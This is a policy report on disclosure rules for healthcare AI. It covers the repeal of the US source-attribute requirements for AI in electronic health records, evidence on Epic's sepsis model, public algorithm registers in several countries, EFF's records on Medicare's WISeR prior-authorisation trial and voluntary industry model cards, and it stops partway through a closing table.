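Many US hospitals use AI that comes with their electronic record system. Some models estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alert staff. Others estimate each patient's chance of readmission soon after discharge. Since January 2025, a certification condition has required vendors of certified record systems to tell their customers how they developed and tested such models. The required facts, called source attributes, include details of training data and patient subgroups that most makers of radiology software leave out of their public documents. The US government finalised the condition's repeal in October 2026, effective 28 December.

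### Why many of these models skip device review

Decision support software is exempt from medical device law if it meets the four criteria in the 21st Century Cures Act. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must use medical information about the patient, it must provide advice to health professionals, and it must let them check the basis of that advice for themselves. A readmission score can plausibly meet all four, since a nurse who sees a high score can read the same record before arranging a follow-up call. Software that only helps to run the hospital, such as a program that predicts missed appointments, falls under a separate exemption for administrative support.

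The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that warns of sepsis as a device, partly because staff who have to act fast have little time to check the basis for the warning. At least one maker obtained FDA authorisation for a sepsis tool in 2024, but hospitals had already used the sepsis models in their record systems for years without FDA review. According to HLTH (2025), the EHR Association, which represents vendors of electronic health records (EHRs), objected in July 2025 that the FDA was moving into areas the certification programme already regulated, and that this double oversight went beyond what the Cures Act allows. The FDA then loosened its reading of the four criteria in January 2026.

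Without an FDA summary, a hospital depends on the vendor's own documentation, which is usually available only to customers.

### What vendors told hospitals before 2025

The best-known example is the sepsis model from Epic Systems, one of the largest US vendors of hospital record systems. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic had reported that the model separated patients with sepsis from the rest with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

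Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They found an AUC of 0.63. They also counted the alerts the model would have raised at a threshold within the range Epic recommended:

- Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model flagged 843 of these (33%) and missed 1,709.
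- The model flagged 6,971 stays in total (18%), so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.
- Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time. Doctors were already treating the rest.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. A different alert threshold would not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds, but retraining the model on local data might have. The study also covered only one health system, and some of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients first.

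Epic had disclosed a performance figure, but hospitals had no published test from outside the company to compare it with, even though the model was already in wide use.

Epic's documentation for its other models had similar gaps. Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) examined documents for 12 commonly used Epic models in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor*. They combined 15 reporting guidelines into a list of 220 items. The median document covered 39% of the list, with a range of 31% to 47%.

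This figure is low partly because 77 of the 220 items appeared in only one guideline. Epic did much better on the items that most guidelines share. Every document gave the model's intended use, its definition of the outcome, its AUC and the results of internal validation, meaning a test on data from the same source as the training data. But half of the documents or fewer covered external validation, measures of uncertainty or the handling of missing data, and many lacked results by race, ethnicity or sex. Hospitals therefore often couldn't tell from the documents whether a model worked elsewhere.

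### What the HTI-1 rule required

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs the certification programme for record systems. Vendors can choose not to take part, but hospitals need certified software for Medicare's interoperability programmes. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

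ONC had required some disclosure about decision support since 2012, according to its history in the Federal Register (2025). Certified software had to show the source of its advice, for example by citing the guideline behind a reminder. This doesn't work for a model that learned from patients' records, because there is no guideline to cite. In January 2024, ONC (2024) therefore issued new criteria for decision support in a rule known as HTI-1 ("Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability").

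The rule covers "predictive" tools, which it defines broadly. Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) quotes the definition: technology that derives relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis in support of decisions. The definition applies regardless of how risky the tool is or whether the FDA considers it a device, so it includes both sepsis alerts and readmission scores.

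Vendors had to provide 31 source attributes for each predictive tool they supplied. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) lists the nine categories these attributes fall into.

| Category | Attributes | What the vendor had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention details | 4 | Who developed the model, who paid for it, and what its output means |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions |
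| Out-of-scope use | 2 | Uses to avoid, and known risks and limitations |
| Development and inputs | 4 | How the developer chose the training data, who the patients were, and whether the model uses facts such as race or age |
| Fairness process | 2 | Steps taken to make the output fair and to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the model on outside data, where, how and on which patients |
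| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness in the developer's data and in outside data, and any studies of patient outcomes |
| Maintenance | 4 | How the model's accuracy and fairness are monitored, and its results on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the model and corrects problems |

This list covers far more about the AI than the rule on 510(k) summaries does. It also includes most of what Lu and colleagues found missing from Epic's documents.

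However, for some of the most important attributes, including external validation, the software only had to indicate when the information was not available. A vendor that had never tested its model on outside data could therefore comply by saying so. That disclosure is still useful to a hospital, which could otherwise assume that the vendor had tested the model but not reported the results. For Epic's sepsis model, it would have given hospitals a reason to run their own test before relying on the reported AUC.

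Even a plain description of what a tool predicts can expose a problem. The California Department of Justice (2026) describes a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using future healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs and left many of them out. A card stating that the score predicts cost would have given anyone who read it carefully a reason to object.

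HTI-1 also required vendors to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied. ONC gave vendors until the end of 2024 to make their software meet the new criteria. In Electronic Health Reporter's *Concerns and Uncertainty in the Wake of Sweeping HTI-1 Rule*, the EHR Association argued that such deadlines left too little time to develop, test and install the changes.

### Who supplied the information and who could see it

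A vendor had to supply attributes only for tools it provided as part of its certified software. If a hospital bought a sepsis model from another company, the record vendor did not have to describe it. Crowell & Moring explain that this was true even if the outside model used data from the record system and showed its results there.

For these third-party tools, the record system only had to provide a place for the information. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health IT society, explains that certain users had to be able to write and revise source attributes themselves. "Third parties" included other developers, publishers and health systems that build their own models. ONC had proposed that the software flag missing third-party attributes but dropped the idea, as Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* noted. A doctor could therefore see scores from two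 sepsis models in the same record system, one with 31 attributes and the other with none.

The rule required vendors to make the source attributes available only to a limited group of users at each customer, not to patients, researchers or hospitals still choosing a record system. The only thing vendors had to publish was a summary of their risk management. An outside auditor therefore could not score the source attributes as Fehr and colleagues scored the websites and papers of European vendors.

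### Whether vendors complied and anyone read the result

Certification is evidence that a product could display the attributes, but much weaker evidence that the descriptions were informative, because a vendor can fill in a field on bias with a sentence that would suit any model. ONC's reasons for the repeal, published in the Federal Register, include no figures on how many vendors gave complete answers or how often they marked external validation as unavailable.

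ONC reported that it had no publicly available evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. Its evidence that clinicians lacked the time and technical background to use them was a letter from the EHR Association, written in April 2025, less than four months after the requirement took effect. The association may well be right about clinicians, but it is not a neutral source, because its members were the companies that had to do the work.

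The lack of public evidence is also unsurprising, because the attributes were in hospitals' private systems. When they need to, vendors can count how often people use a function. For another certification criterion, on reconciling a patient's records from different sources, ONC cited test reports from three large vendors, including one showing that Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications. Similar figures for source attributes would have largely settled the question, but ONC cited none.

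Users of record systems gave the opposite account, but without numbers. The American Hospital Association (2026), which has nearly 5,000 member organisations, had heard from hospitals that the attributes helped them choose and introduce AI tools. WEDI, a health data exchange group, had heard that physicians found the decision support criterion valuable. These reports are second-hand, and neither group named a hospital that had rejected a model because of the information disclosed.

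### The repeal

ONC proposed removing the source attributes on 29 December 2025, in a rule called HTI-5. By then, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes, ONC was calling them the "AI model card" requirements. It also proposed removing the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Besides the lack of evidence that anyone read the attributes, it gave several reasons:

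- The expected benefits had not appeared. ONC had once estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis detection alone, because hospitals would choose more accurate models. It had found no evidence that the attributes improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI.
- The requirements were uneven. They applied to certified record vendors but not to other companies selling similar AI, and ONC lacked the authority to change that.
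- Vendors found the work burdensome and considered it harmful to innovation.
- President Trump had revoked two executive orders that ONC cited when it adopted HTI-1, and a new order called for a review of related rules.

The last reason explains the timing of the repeal better than it justifies the repeal. ONC itself pointed out that it had proposed the source attributes in April 2023, more than six months before President Biden issued the main order on AI.

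ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a healthcare AI blog essay, summarises ONC's reasons for removing the attributes: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. In the rule itself, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC also predicts that lighter certification will attract more competitors and so give hospitals more choice. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the government's audit office, gives the effective date as 28 December, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January.

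ONC did change other parts of its proposal. It had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed only 14 and revised seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). For example, it kept the basic privacy and security requirements that the American Hospital Association had defended. It removed the source attributes even though, according to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the comments on them opposed the repeal. The EHR Association (2026) was pleased that ONC had adopted some of its recommendations but did not say whether any of these concerned the source attributes.

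### How well the arguments hold up

The opponents mainly argue that ONC was looking at the wrong readers. With a sepsis model, for example, the people who need to know about the training data are those who choose the model, set it up and check it later, rather than the clinicians who see its alerts. AHIMA (2026), an association of health information professionals, and the Health IT End-Users Alliance (2026) both wrote that the attributes help with purchasing decisions. The two letters are not fully independent, since the alliance's contact person works for AHIMA. The argument still makes sense, and it means that the habits of bedside clinicians are weak evidence of whether the attributes were useful.

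The available evidence doesn't prove that purchasing teams used the source attributes. California's letter comes closest to direct evidence, because the state's attorney general had been asking hospitals about their algorithms since August 2022. Many hospitals reported that they relied on vendors' assurances that a tool was unbiased and had little insight into how vendors built their models. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. Much of the inquiry predates the source attributes, and the answers show that hospitals lacked information, but not what they did once they had it.

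AHIMA also argued that it was too early to judge, and the dates support this. ONC had estimated the benefits over ten years, but it published its proposal less than a year after the attributes became compulsory. A hospital that read a disappointing card in early 2025 would still have needed time to test the model, find an alternative and change its systems. Researchers would then have needed more time to measure the effect on patients. ONC concluded that its original assumption about the attributes' value "was incorrect", but that early, the evidence could only show that their value was still unproven.

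ONC's complaint about uneven treatment is stronger, and it helps explain why the benefits might never have arrived. The estimated savings depended on hospitals replacing weak models with better ones. A hospital would have had to compare its record vendor's sepsis model with products from other companies, which did not have to supply any attributes. California replied that the government should not lower its standards to match the least regulated companies, and that certification influences the whole market because nearly every hospital uses certified software. That is a fair argument for keeping the rule, but keeping it would not have given hospitals the attributes of the other companies' products.

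The cost argument is hard to assess. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports savings of $108.1 million a year, which the government values at $1.55 billion in total. But these figures cover all the changes in the rule, not only the end of the source attributes. Vendors had also presumably done much of the initial work by the end of 2024, so the repeal mostly saves them the cost of updating existing cards and writing new ones.

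ONC's weakest reason for the repeal is that other rules already cover the safety of algorithms. Many models in record systems are exempt from FDA device review, and the FDA had just loosened its reading of the exemption. The EHR Association, which represents vendors, had objected to FDA oversight in 2025 partly because ONC already regulated the same software. ONC then withdrew its AI requirements in 2026, partly on the grounds that the FDA was responsible. If both arguments are accepted, neither agency reviews exempt models for accuracy.

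The FDA's authority over some tools and the nondiscrimination rule would both remain without the criteria, so the Health IT End-Users Alliance exaggerated when it warned that there would be no regulatory framework for AI in health IT. It made a better practical suggestion when it asked ONC to collect and publish users' opinions on which attributes they found useful, so that vendors could concentrate on those. The Regulatory Review suggested making the attributes machine-readable and combining them with continuous monitoring. Software could then compare models or flag a patient outside a model's tested population, which would partly answer the objection that clinicians have no time to read the attributes.

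### The duties that remain

Vendors still have to supply the attributes until 28 December. After that, under the repeal, they can leave their existing cards in place but will not have to update them. A card from 2025 could then describe a model that the vendor has since retrained, so hospitals should check a card's date before relying on it.

The main federal rule that still applies to these models regardless of their device status is section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in healthcare. Hospitals and other providers that receive federal funding must make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Hospitals could learn from one group of source attributes whether a model used such inputs. From late December hospitals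 will still have these duties, but record vendors will no longer have to give them this information, even if they ask for it. California warns in its letter that compliance will become much harder as a result.

Section 1557 also covers only part of what the source attributes covered. It concerns unfair treatment of particular groups, not overall accuracy, so a sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases in every group could still comply.

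State law adds some protection. California's attorney general has warned that a provider could break state law by using software that double-books patients because it predicts they will miss their appointments. The University of California San Francisco found that a model of this kind led to more double-booking for poorer and marginalised patients. Here too, the warning covers how providers use the software and doesn't require the vendor to publish anything.

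Vendors can still face legal action for false claims. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with a healthcare AI company over allegedly false statements about its products. Such cases can deter vendors from inventing accuracy figures, but not from withholding them. A hospital that wants the 31 attributes for a new model will therefore have to require them in its contract.

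## What public bodies disclose about their own health AI

Governments that ask companies to be open about medical AI also use AI. A health department might use it to sort letters, and a public insurer might use it when deciding whether to pay for an operation. Several countries therefore ask their authorities to describe such tools publicly, often in an algorithm register, which lists the algorithms an authority uses.

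Public bodies' descriptions of their own health AI can leave out most of what matters to patients. The US agency that runs Medicare publicly described the safeguards in a trial of AI-assisted payment decisions. In early 2026, it wrote to four of the six companies in the trial about late decisions, missing letters, questionable refusals and a website that had not opened. The agency's letters became public in late October, after a lawsuit.

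### The British register

In the UK, public bodies describe their tools using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template that dates from 2022. Using it was voluntary until the government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to publish records. This requirement is government policy, not law. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies it to central departments and to public bodies that provide services or deal directly with the public. A tool needs a record if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or if members of the public use it directly.

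The Department of Health and Social Care, NHS England and the medicines regulator, MHRA, must therefore publish records for any tools that meet the test. The government only encourages the wider public sector, including NHS hospitals, to do the same. Wales also relies on encouragement. According to Life Sciences Hub Wales, the country's AI commission for health and social care has endorsed the standard, and the Welsh centre for digital public services recommends it to public organisations.

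*Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in Government, 2025), written by the team behind the standard, describes it as internationally renowned. The government also met its own target for using it. An article published by the OECD reports that departments had published records of all their identified tools by the end of 2025, when the register held 125 records. That total covers every area of government, so it doesn't show how many of the records are for health tools.

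The target also covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, which left out any they had missed or introduced later. It excluded the public bodies associated with each department. This exclusion matters in health because the department makes policy, while other bodies run services and regulate products. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether the department used AI to automate decisions about access to public services, the minister's reply, *Department of Health and Social Care* (Ahmed, 2026), began by describing the department's work on policy and strategy. The department could have met the target even if NHS England and the MHRA had published nothing.

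One health entry on the register comes from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments. Computer Weekly describes the listed tool as a way for staff to search NICE's published guidance. It is good that NICE lists it, but the stakes are fairly low because staff who doubt an answer can look up the guidance. A patient would learn more from a record of software that affects who gets treatment and how soon.

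Public bodies can also withhold information from a record if publishing it could endanger health and safety, harm law enforcement or someone's commercial interests, or help people cheat the system. The last reason makes sense for fraud-detection software, but it is much weaker for a tool that sorts patients by urgency. Under the commercial exemption, a vendor's trade secrecy claims can also limit what a public body tells citizens about software it buys.

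The Government Digital Service reports that in March 2026 it evaluated how well the records increase public understanding of, and trust in, the government's use of algorithms. To find out whether any records are missing, an auditor would instead need to compile a separate list of the tools in use, for example from contracts and freedom of information requests, and look for each tool on the register. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for British health bodies.

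### Schemes in the US, Australia and the Netherlands

Other countries have made different choices about who has to publish and how much detail to give.

| Scheme | Kind of commitment | What one entry describes | Main limit for health |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK transparency records | Government policy, compulsory for departments and some other public bodies | One tool | NHS hospitals are only encouraged to take part |
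| US AI use inventories | Law, with instructions from the White House | One use of AI | Private hospitals and state authorities are outside the scheme |
| Australian transparency statements | Government policy, compulsory for most federal agencies | One agency's overall approach | Public hospitals belong to the states |
| Dutch algorithm register | Launched in 2022 as a voluntary scheme | One algorithm | Most hospitals are private foundations |

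The US scheme is the most relevant to patient care. The health department's inventory covers its agencies, including the FDA and the agency that runs Medicare. The Department of Veterans Affairs runs a large hospital system, so its separate inventory can include tools that clinicians use on patients. Both inventories also include office software, so an auditor has to sort the entries by purpose before counting the tools that affect care.

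Australia's disclosures don't provide a list of individual health tools to count. An agency explains in general terms why and how it uses AI and how it monitors it, without having to name any product. Such a statement might satisfy a reader who wants to know whether the health department has a policy, but it can't be used to check an item such as "is the number of training cases stated?", because it isn't about any particular model.

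The Dutch register describes individual algorithms, but municipalities and many other authorities outside health also use it, so its overall size doesn't show how many health algorithms have been disclosed. An algorithm's absence from a voluntary register is weak evidence of a breach, since the authority may never have been required to list it.

### How Medicare's trial works

Medicare is the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. Doctors in traditional Medicare have rarely needed permission before treating a patient. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), due to run until the end of 2031. It covers 13 services, including knee arthroscopy for arthritis and implants that stimulate nerves, in Arizona, New Jersey,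 Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS chose services with a history of fraud or overuse.

A doctor who wants to know in advance whether Medicare will pay sends a request for prior authorisation. In each state, one private technology company checks these requests against Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS wants software to approve requests automatically where possible, but a clinician must review a request before the company can refuse it. The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary. A doctor who skips this process can still treat the patient, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

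The companies earn money from refusals. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company's fee for a refusal depends on what Medicare usually spends on that service in the region. The company gets nothing if the refusal is later overturned, and only one payment per patient for each service. CMS also lowers the fee if the company's decisions are too slow or inaccurate. Courthouse News reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, put the companies' share at up to 20% of the savings.

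In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS committed to "timeliness, accuracy, and transparency" in the trial. It set a 72-hour limit for decisions on requests sent through the companies' online portals, and said it would monitor whether companies met the limit and take corrective action against those that didn't. It also promised to audit decisions and penalise inappropriate refusals.

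CMS uses "transparency" more narrowly on its main page about the trial, where it lists the aim of increasing transparency "on existing Medicare coverage policy". A doctor might therefore get a clearer explanation of the coverage rules without learning anything about the software that applies them.

### What the records added

On 29 January 2026, EFF asked CMS for records under the US Freedom of Information Act. *FOIA Request* (2026) quotes CMS's promise to monitor the 72-hour limit and asks for the contracts, any audits, and any tests of the software for accuracy, bias or invented information. According to EFF's complaint, CMS acknowledged the request in February but had released nothing when EFF sued in March. An EFF lawyer told Courthouse News that the agency had given no reason for the delay.

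CMS then released documents in stages. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September and more than 800 further pages on 27 October. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the second set, which included CMS's letters to four of the six companies. The table is based on Hanson's Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

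| Company and state | Date in 2026 | Problem raised by CMS | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | It took full responsibility and had resolved most causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February | Its portal had not opened by 5 February, despite an extension | None in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | The faults were technical and did not affect clinical review |
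| Virtix Health, Washington | 17 March | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and patterns of refusal raised questions | None in the release |

The letters varied in severity. EFF describes them as requests for information or for corrective action plans, and a request for information is closer to a question than a penalty. But CMS threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer if it missed its deadlines. Hanson names Innovaccer as the company that had to submit a corrective action plan, while EFF's September article names Virtix. Both may be right, since the article concerned an earlier set of records.

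CMS deserves some credit for the letters. It had promised to monitor the companies and act on failures, and it was doing so within weeks of the launch. But Nonalgorithmic points out that CMS did not make its demands public at the time. A New Jersey doctor waiting for an answer in February could read on CMS's website about the 72-hour limit, but not about the hundreds of other cases that were also overdue.

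EFF also found a status report that mentioned a request unanswered after 83 days. Some late requests may not have broken the 72-hour promise, because CMS had warned that requests sent through Medicare's regional contractors could take longer. That exception doesn't explain Genzeon's backlog, since CMS told the company that its agreement required an initial decision within three days.

EFF also reports that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more requests than it approved. These figures are a good reason to examine the decisions, but they don't show the decisions were wrong. CMS chose these services because it believed doctors often provided them unnecessarily, so a high refusal rate might mean the trial was working. An independent clinician would have to review a sample of the refusals to determine whether they were justified.

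CMS had told the public that it would reduce payments for poor performance, and the records include an internal guide that gives the size of the reduction. According to EFF, a low quality score cuts payments by only 5% to 10%. A company that would normally earn $100 for a refusal would still earn at least $90. A company loses the whole fee if a refusal is successfully appealed, which is a stronger deterrent, but only if patients or doctors appeal. CMS can also withhold payments or remove a company from the trial.

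In Ohio, the public description of the trial may for a time have been wrong about whether Innovaccer was assessing requests at all. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. Until the software was ready, it planned to approve every request automatically, with no assessment by AI or by people. It said this was the only option because CMS would not delay the start. An outsider who saw a high approval rate in Ohio could easily have concluded that the software applied loose criteria.

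A planning document from June 2025 also goes beyond CMS's public description of the trial. CMS tells the public that WISeR applies to a narrow set of non-emergency services with published coverage criteria. The document raises the possibility of adding air ambulances, cancer treatment, MRI scans and some drugs without public criteria. CMS had said openly that it might add services, but patients and doctors would probably have wanted to comment on this list in particular.

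### CMS's answer and the evidence of harm

CMS does not appear to have replied directly to the October release. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) presents EFF's criticism alongside CMS's earlier description of the trial. CMS says that licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay, that Medicare's coverage rules have not changed, and that doctors can choose between asking for approval in advance and having their claim reviewed afterwards.

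EFF doubts that review by a clinician is enough. It argues that software recommendations often influence the people who check them, and it asks whether reviewers have the time and authority to disagree. Both sides could be right, since a clinician could sign every refusal, as CMS requires, after looking at the file for 30 seconds. CMS could help settle the dispute by publishing how long reviews take and how often reviewers reject the software's recommendation.

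The only figures that seem to address this come from Texas. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, citing Washington Post Intelligence, reports that about 62% of requests there were approved on first submission and 84% after review by physicians. Nonalgorithmic interprets this as humans reversing more than half of the cases that the AI had not approved. The arithmetic is correct, since 22 of the remaining 38 percentage points, or 58%, became approvals. But "first submission" suggests that some doctors may have been approved on a second attempt after sending a missing document, in which case the software was right to withhold approval the first time. The figures don't distinguish the software's mistakes from incomplete paperwork. Nonalgorithmic also says the public learned these figures from CMS's records, but they came from press reporting.

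The evidence of harm to patients is worrying but incomplete. In March 2026, medical providers who completed a feedback form about Innovaccer described patients crying in pain while waiting for approval. People with bad experiences are more likely to fill in such a form, so it can't show how common these delays were. A Washington State Hospital Association survey of 16 hospitals, cited by Hanson, is somewhat better evidence. Approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had once completed in about two weeks. Hanson notes that CMS's letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

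### Checking WISeR like a vendor's product

An auditor can ask CMS the same questions that earlier auditors asked the makers of radiology software. The table covers CMS's main page on the trial, its FAQ and its note on payment. The last column lists what EFF found in the records, and a blank means only that EFF's summaries don't cover that subject.

| Item | CMS's public explanations | Added by the records |
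|---|---|---|
| Purpose and services | Yes | Ideas for further services |
| Companies involved | Yes | Contracts, and applications from 66 companies |
| Uses to avoid | Yes: emergencies, inpatient-only services and services where delay is a substantial risk | |
| Role of humans | Yes: a clinician reviews every refusal | |
| Type of AI | Only general terms such as "enhanced technology" | |
| Training data | No | |
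| Accuracy | Plans to measure it, but no results | How CMS measures quality |
| Results for different groups of patients | No | |
| Speed of decisions | A 72-hour limit, but no results | Delays at several companies |
| Companies' financial interest | The method, but not the size of the reductions | Reductions of 5% to 10% |
| Monitoring after launch | A promise of audits and corrective action | Letters to four companies |

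CMS did well on the items that describe the programme and badly on those that describe the AI, much as the European radiology vendors did. It disclosed some things that vendors seldom do, including how it pays the companies. But a patient reading its explanations could not find out what kind of model had assessed the request, or whether the model worked equally well for everyone.

CMS's vague wording is part of the problem. It writes that clinicians will follow "standardized, transparent and evidence-based procedures", which could describe almost any medical review, with or without AI. "Enhanced technology" could mean a program that checks whether a form is complete or a model that predicts whether a treatment is necessary. These tools carry very different risks, so an auditor should give CMS little credit for the phrase.

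CMS probably has at least some of the missing accuracy results but hasn't published them. It says it audits the companies' decisions and uses the results to set their payments, so it should have figures on how often each company was wrong. It could publish these by state without disclosing any patient's details or any company's code. The software may not have been tested for bias at all. EFF asked for any such tests, and its list of the released documents doesn't include any, although the companies' applications may describe some. CMS was still releasing records in the autumn, so tests could yet appear.

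Public descriptions also go out of date. CMS's answers to common questions give 5 January as the target date for opening the portals, but don't mention that Ohio's portal missed both that date and the extended one. A register entry written before the launch would also have been wrong about the service, even though it described the plan accurately. A yearly update is too slow for a tool that affects access to treatment. Within the first two months, Innovaccer's portal opened late, Genzeon built up its backlog and Zyter failed to send its letters.

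A better record for such a tool would combine a fixed description with figures that the authority updates every month. The most useful figures would be the number of requests, the share decided on time, the share refused, and the share of refusals later overturned by clinicians or on appeal. CMS was already collecting request volumes and decision times, which appear in the status reports that EFF obtained. The commercial and security reasons for withholding details of an algorithm hardly apply to these figures, because they describe how well a public service treats the people who depend on it.

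## Industry pledges, voluntary model cards and what buyers obtain

Hospitals will depend more on what companies volunteer and what contracts require after the US source attributes end on 28 December 2026. US industry has made three prominent promises: a pledge by 28 healthcare providers and insurers, a model card from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), and a disclosure programme for radiology software. Nobody appears to have checked whether the participants in any of them did what they promised. Buyers who ask vendors directly can learn more, but often only after weeks of follow-up.

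### The pledge of December 2023

Brainard, Tanden and Prabhakar (2023), in *Delivering on the Promise of AI to Improve Health Outcomes*, announced the pledge for the White House. The 28 signatories included Duke Health, Mass General Brigham and CVS Health. They promised to:

- tell users when they receive content that is largely AI-generated and that no person has reviewed or edited
- follow a risk management framework when they use applications built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, and deal with any harm those applications cause
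- investigate and develop valuable uses of AI responsibly.

The first promise is specific enough to test. An outsider could check the second only if the signatories published their frameworks, and almost any AI project would satisfy the third. None of the three requires a signatory to disclose training data or test results, so a hospital could keep all three without telling anyone how well its models work.

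The announcement contained no deadline and no request for progress reports. CHAI led and organised the initiative, according to the National Law Review. The group later grew to nearly 40 health systems and insurers, according to Cedars-Sinai, which joined later. The White House statement is now available only as an archived document from a previous administration, and there seems to be no published follow-up.

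### CHAI's model card

CHAI is a public-private partnership with nearly 3,000 member organisations, including 218 health systems, according to its *Who we are* page. Its model card describes a tool in a particular use, such as finding bleeding on brain scans. In the *Applied Model Card Template*, the developer gives a goal, result and interpretation for each measure, including measures of fairness and safety, and describes the test data behind it.

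CHAI announced a public registry for these cards in February 2025. Healthcare Dive reported that developers could add cards for free without being CHAI members. CHAI's *Applied Model Card* lists 36 organisations that back the registry, and it names one completed card, for Aidoc's brain bleed software. CHAI's *Case Study* (2026) mentions another, from Nabla. Neither document gives the total number of cards.

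The number of backers is a poor substitute for that total, because backing the registry doesn't commit an organisation to publishing a card. The 36 backers include the American Heart Association, several hospitals, and Innovaccer, whose portal opened late in Medicare's trial. Only two of them, Duke Health and Rush University System for Health, were also original signatories of the White House pledge.

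A card in the registry does not prove that a product works. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI creates central repository for AI model cards* describes inclusion as a "stamp of approval" for filling in the card correctly, which does not involve validating the model. CHAI says the registry is not meant to certify products.

Nabla's completed model card gives buyers useful information but leaves some questions unanswered. Nabla's software listens to medical appointments and drafts the notes. According to MedOne Systems' *IRM Requirements* (2026), which summarises the card, Nabla reports average accuracy of 95% and warns that the software may misinterpret complex medical terms in difficult audio conditions. The card also covers a randomised trial in which clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" and there was one mild adverse event. Few of the radiology vendors in the European audit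 published anything as candid. But the summary doesn't define the 95%. If it means that 95% of words are correct, a 2,000-word conversation would produce about 100 errors, most of them presumably harmless. A buyer would want to know how many involve drugs or doses.

Some vendors give customers more model cards than they publish. Aidoc's *Transparency as the New Normal for Clinical AI* states the company shares model cards with its customers and updates them with every release. Counting only public cards therefore understates what buyers receive, though it is the right way to judge public disclosure.

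### The radiologists' programme

The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs an online directory of AI products for US imaging practices. In November 2023 the ACR launched Transparent-AI, in which makers volunteer extra details about their products. These include the intended user, the patients' age range and the scanner models used in performance tests, according to an ACR article by the radiologist Wald. Makers that take part get a badge on their product listing.

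Eight vendors, including GE HealthCare and Siemens Healthineers, had joined Transparent-AI at launch, Radiology Business reported. In February 2024, the American College of Radiology (2024) added one product from Gleamer to Transparent-AI and 11 products to the main directory. The College's April update added one product from Visage to Transparent-AI and 12 products to the directory. In July, Perspectum joined Transparent-AI with three products, and the College added three to the directory. Across these three updates, 5 products joined Transparent-AI and 26 joined the directory. A further update from the College added several Aidoc products but gave no running total.

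At least 11 vendors have therefore taken part. The number of products is harder to determine, but many could be included. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) counted 1,039 radiology devices on the FDA's list in December 2025. A vendor can also join with one product and leave out the rest.

Wald explains that the directory lists every FDA-cleared imaging product on sale in the US, so Radiology Business was too generous in describing it as a place to find algorithms "vetted for performance". The badge shows only that the maker volunteered information.

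| Promise | Participants | Completed public cards | Published check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledge | 28 at first, later nearly 40 | Does not call for any | None found |
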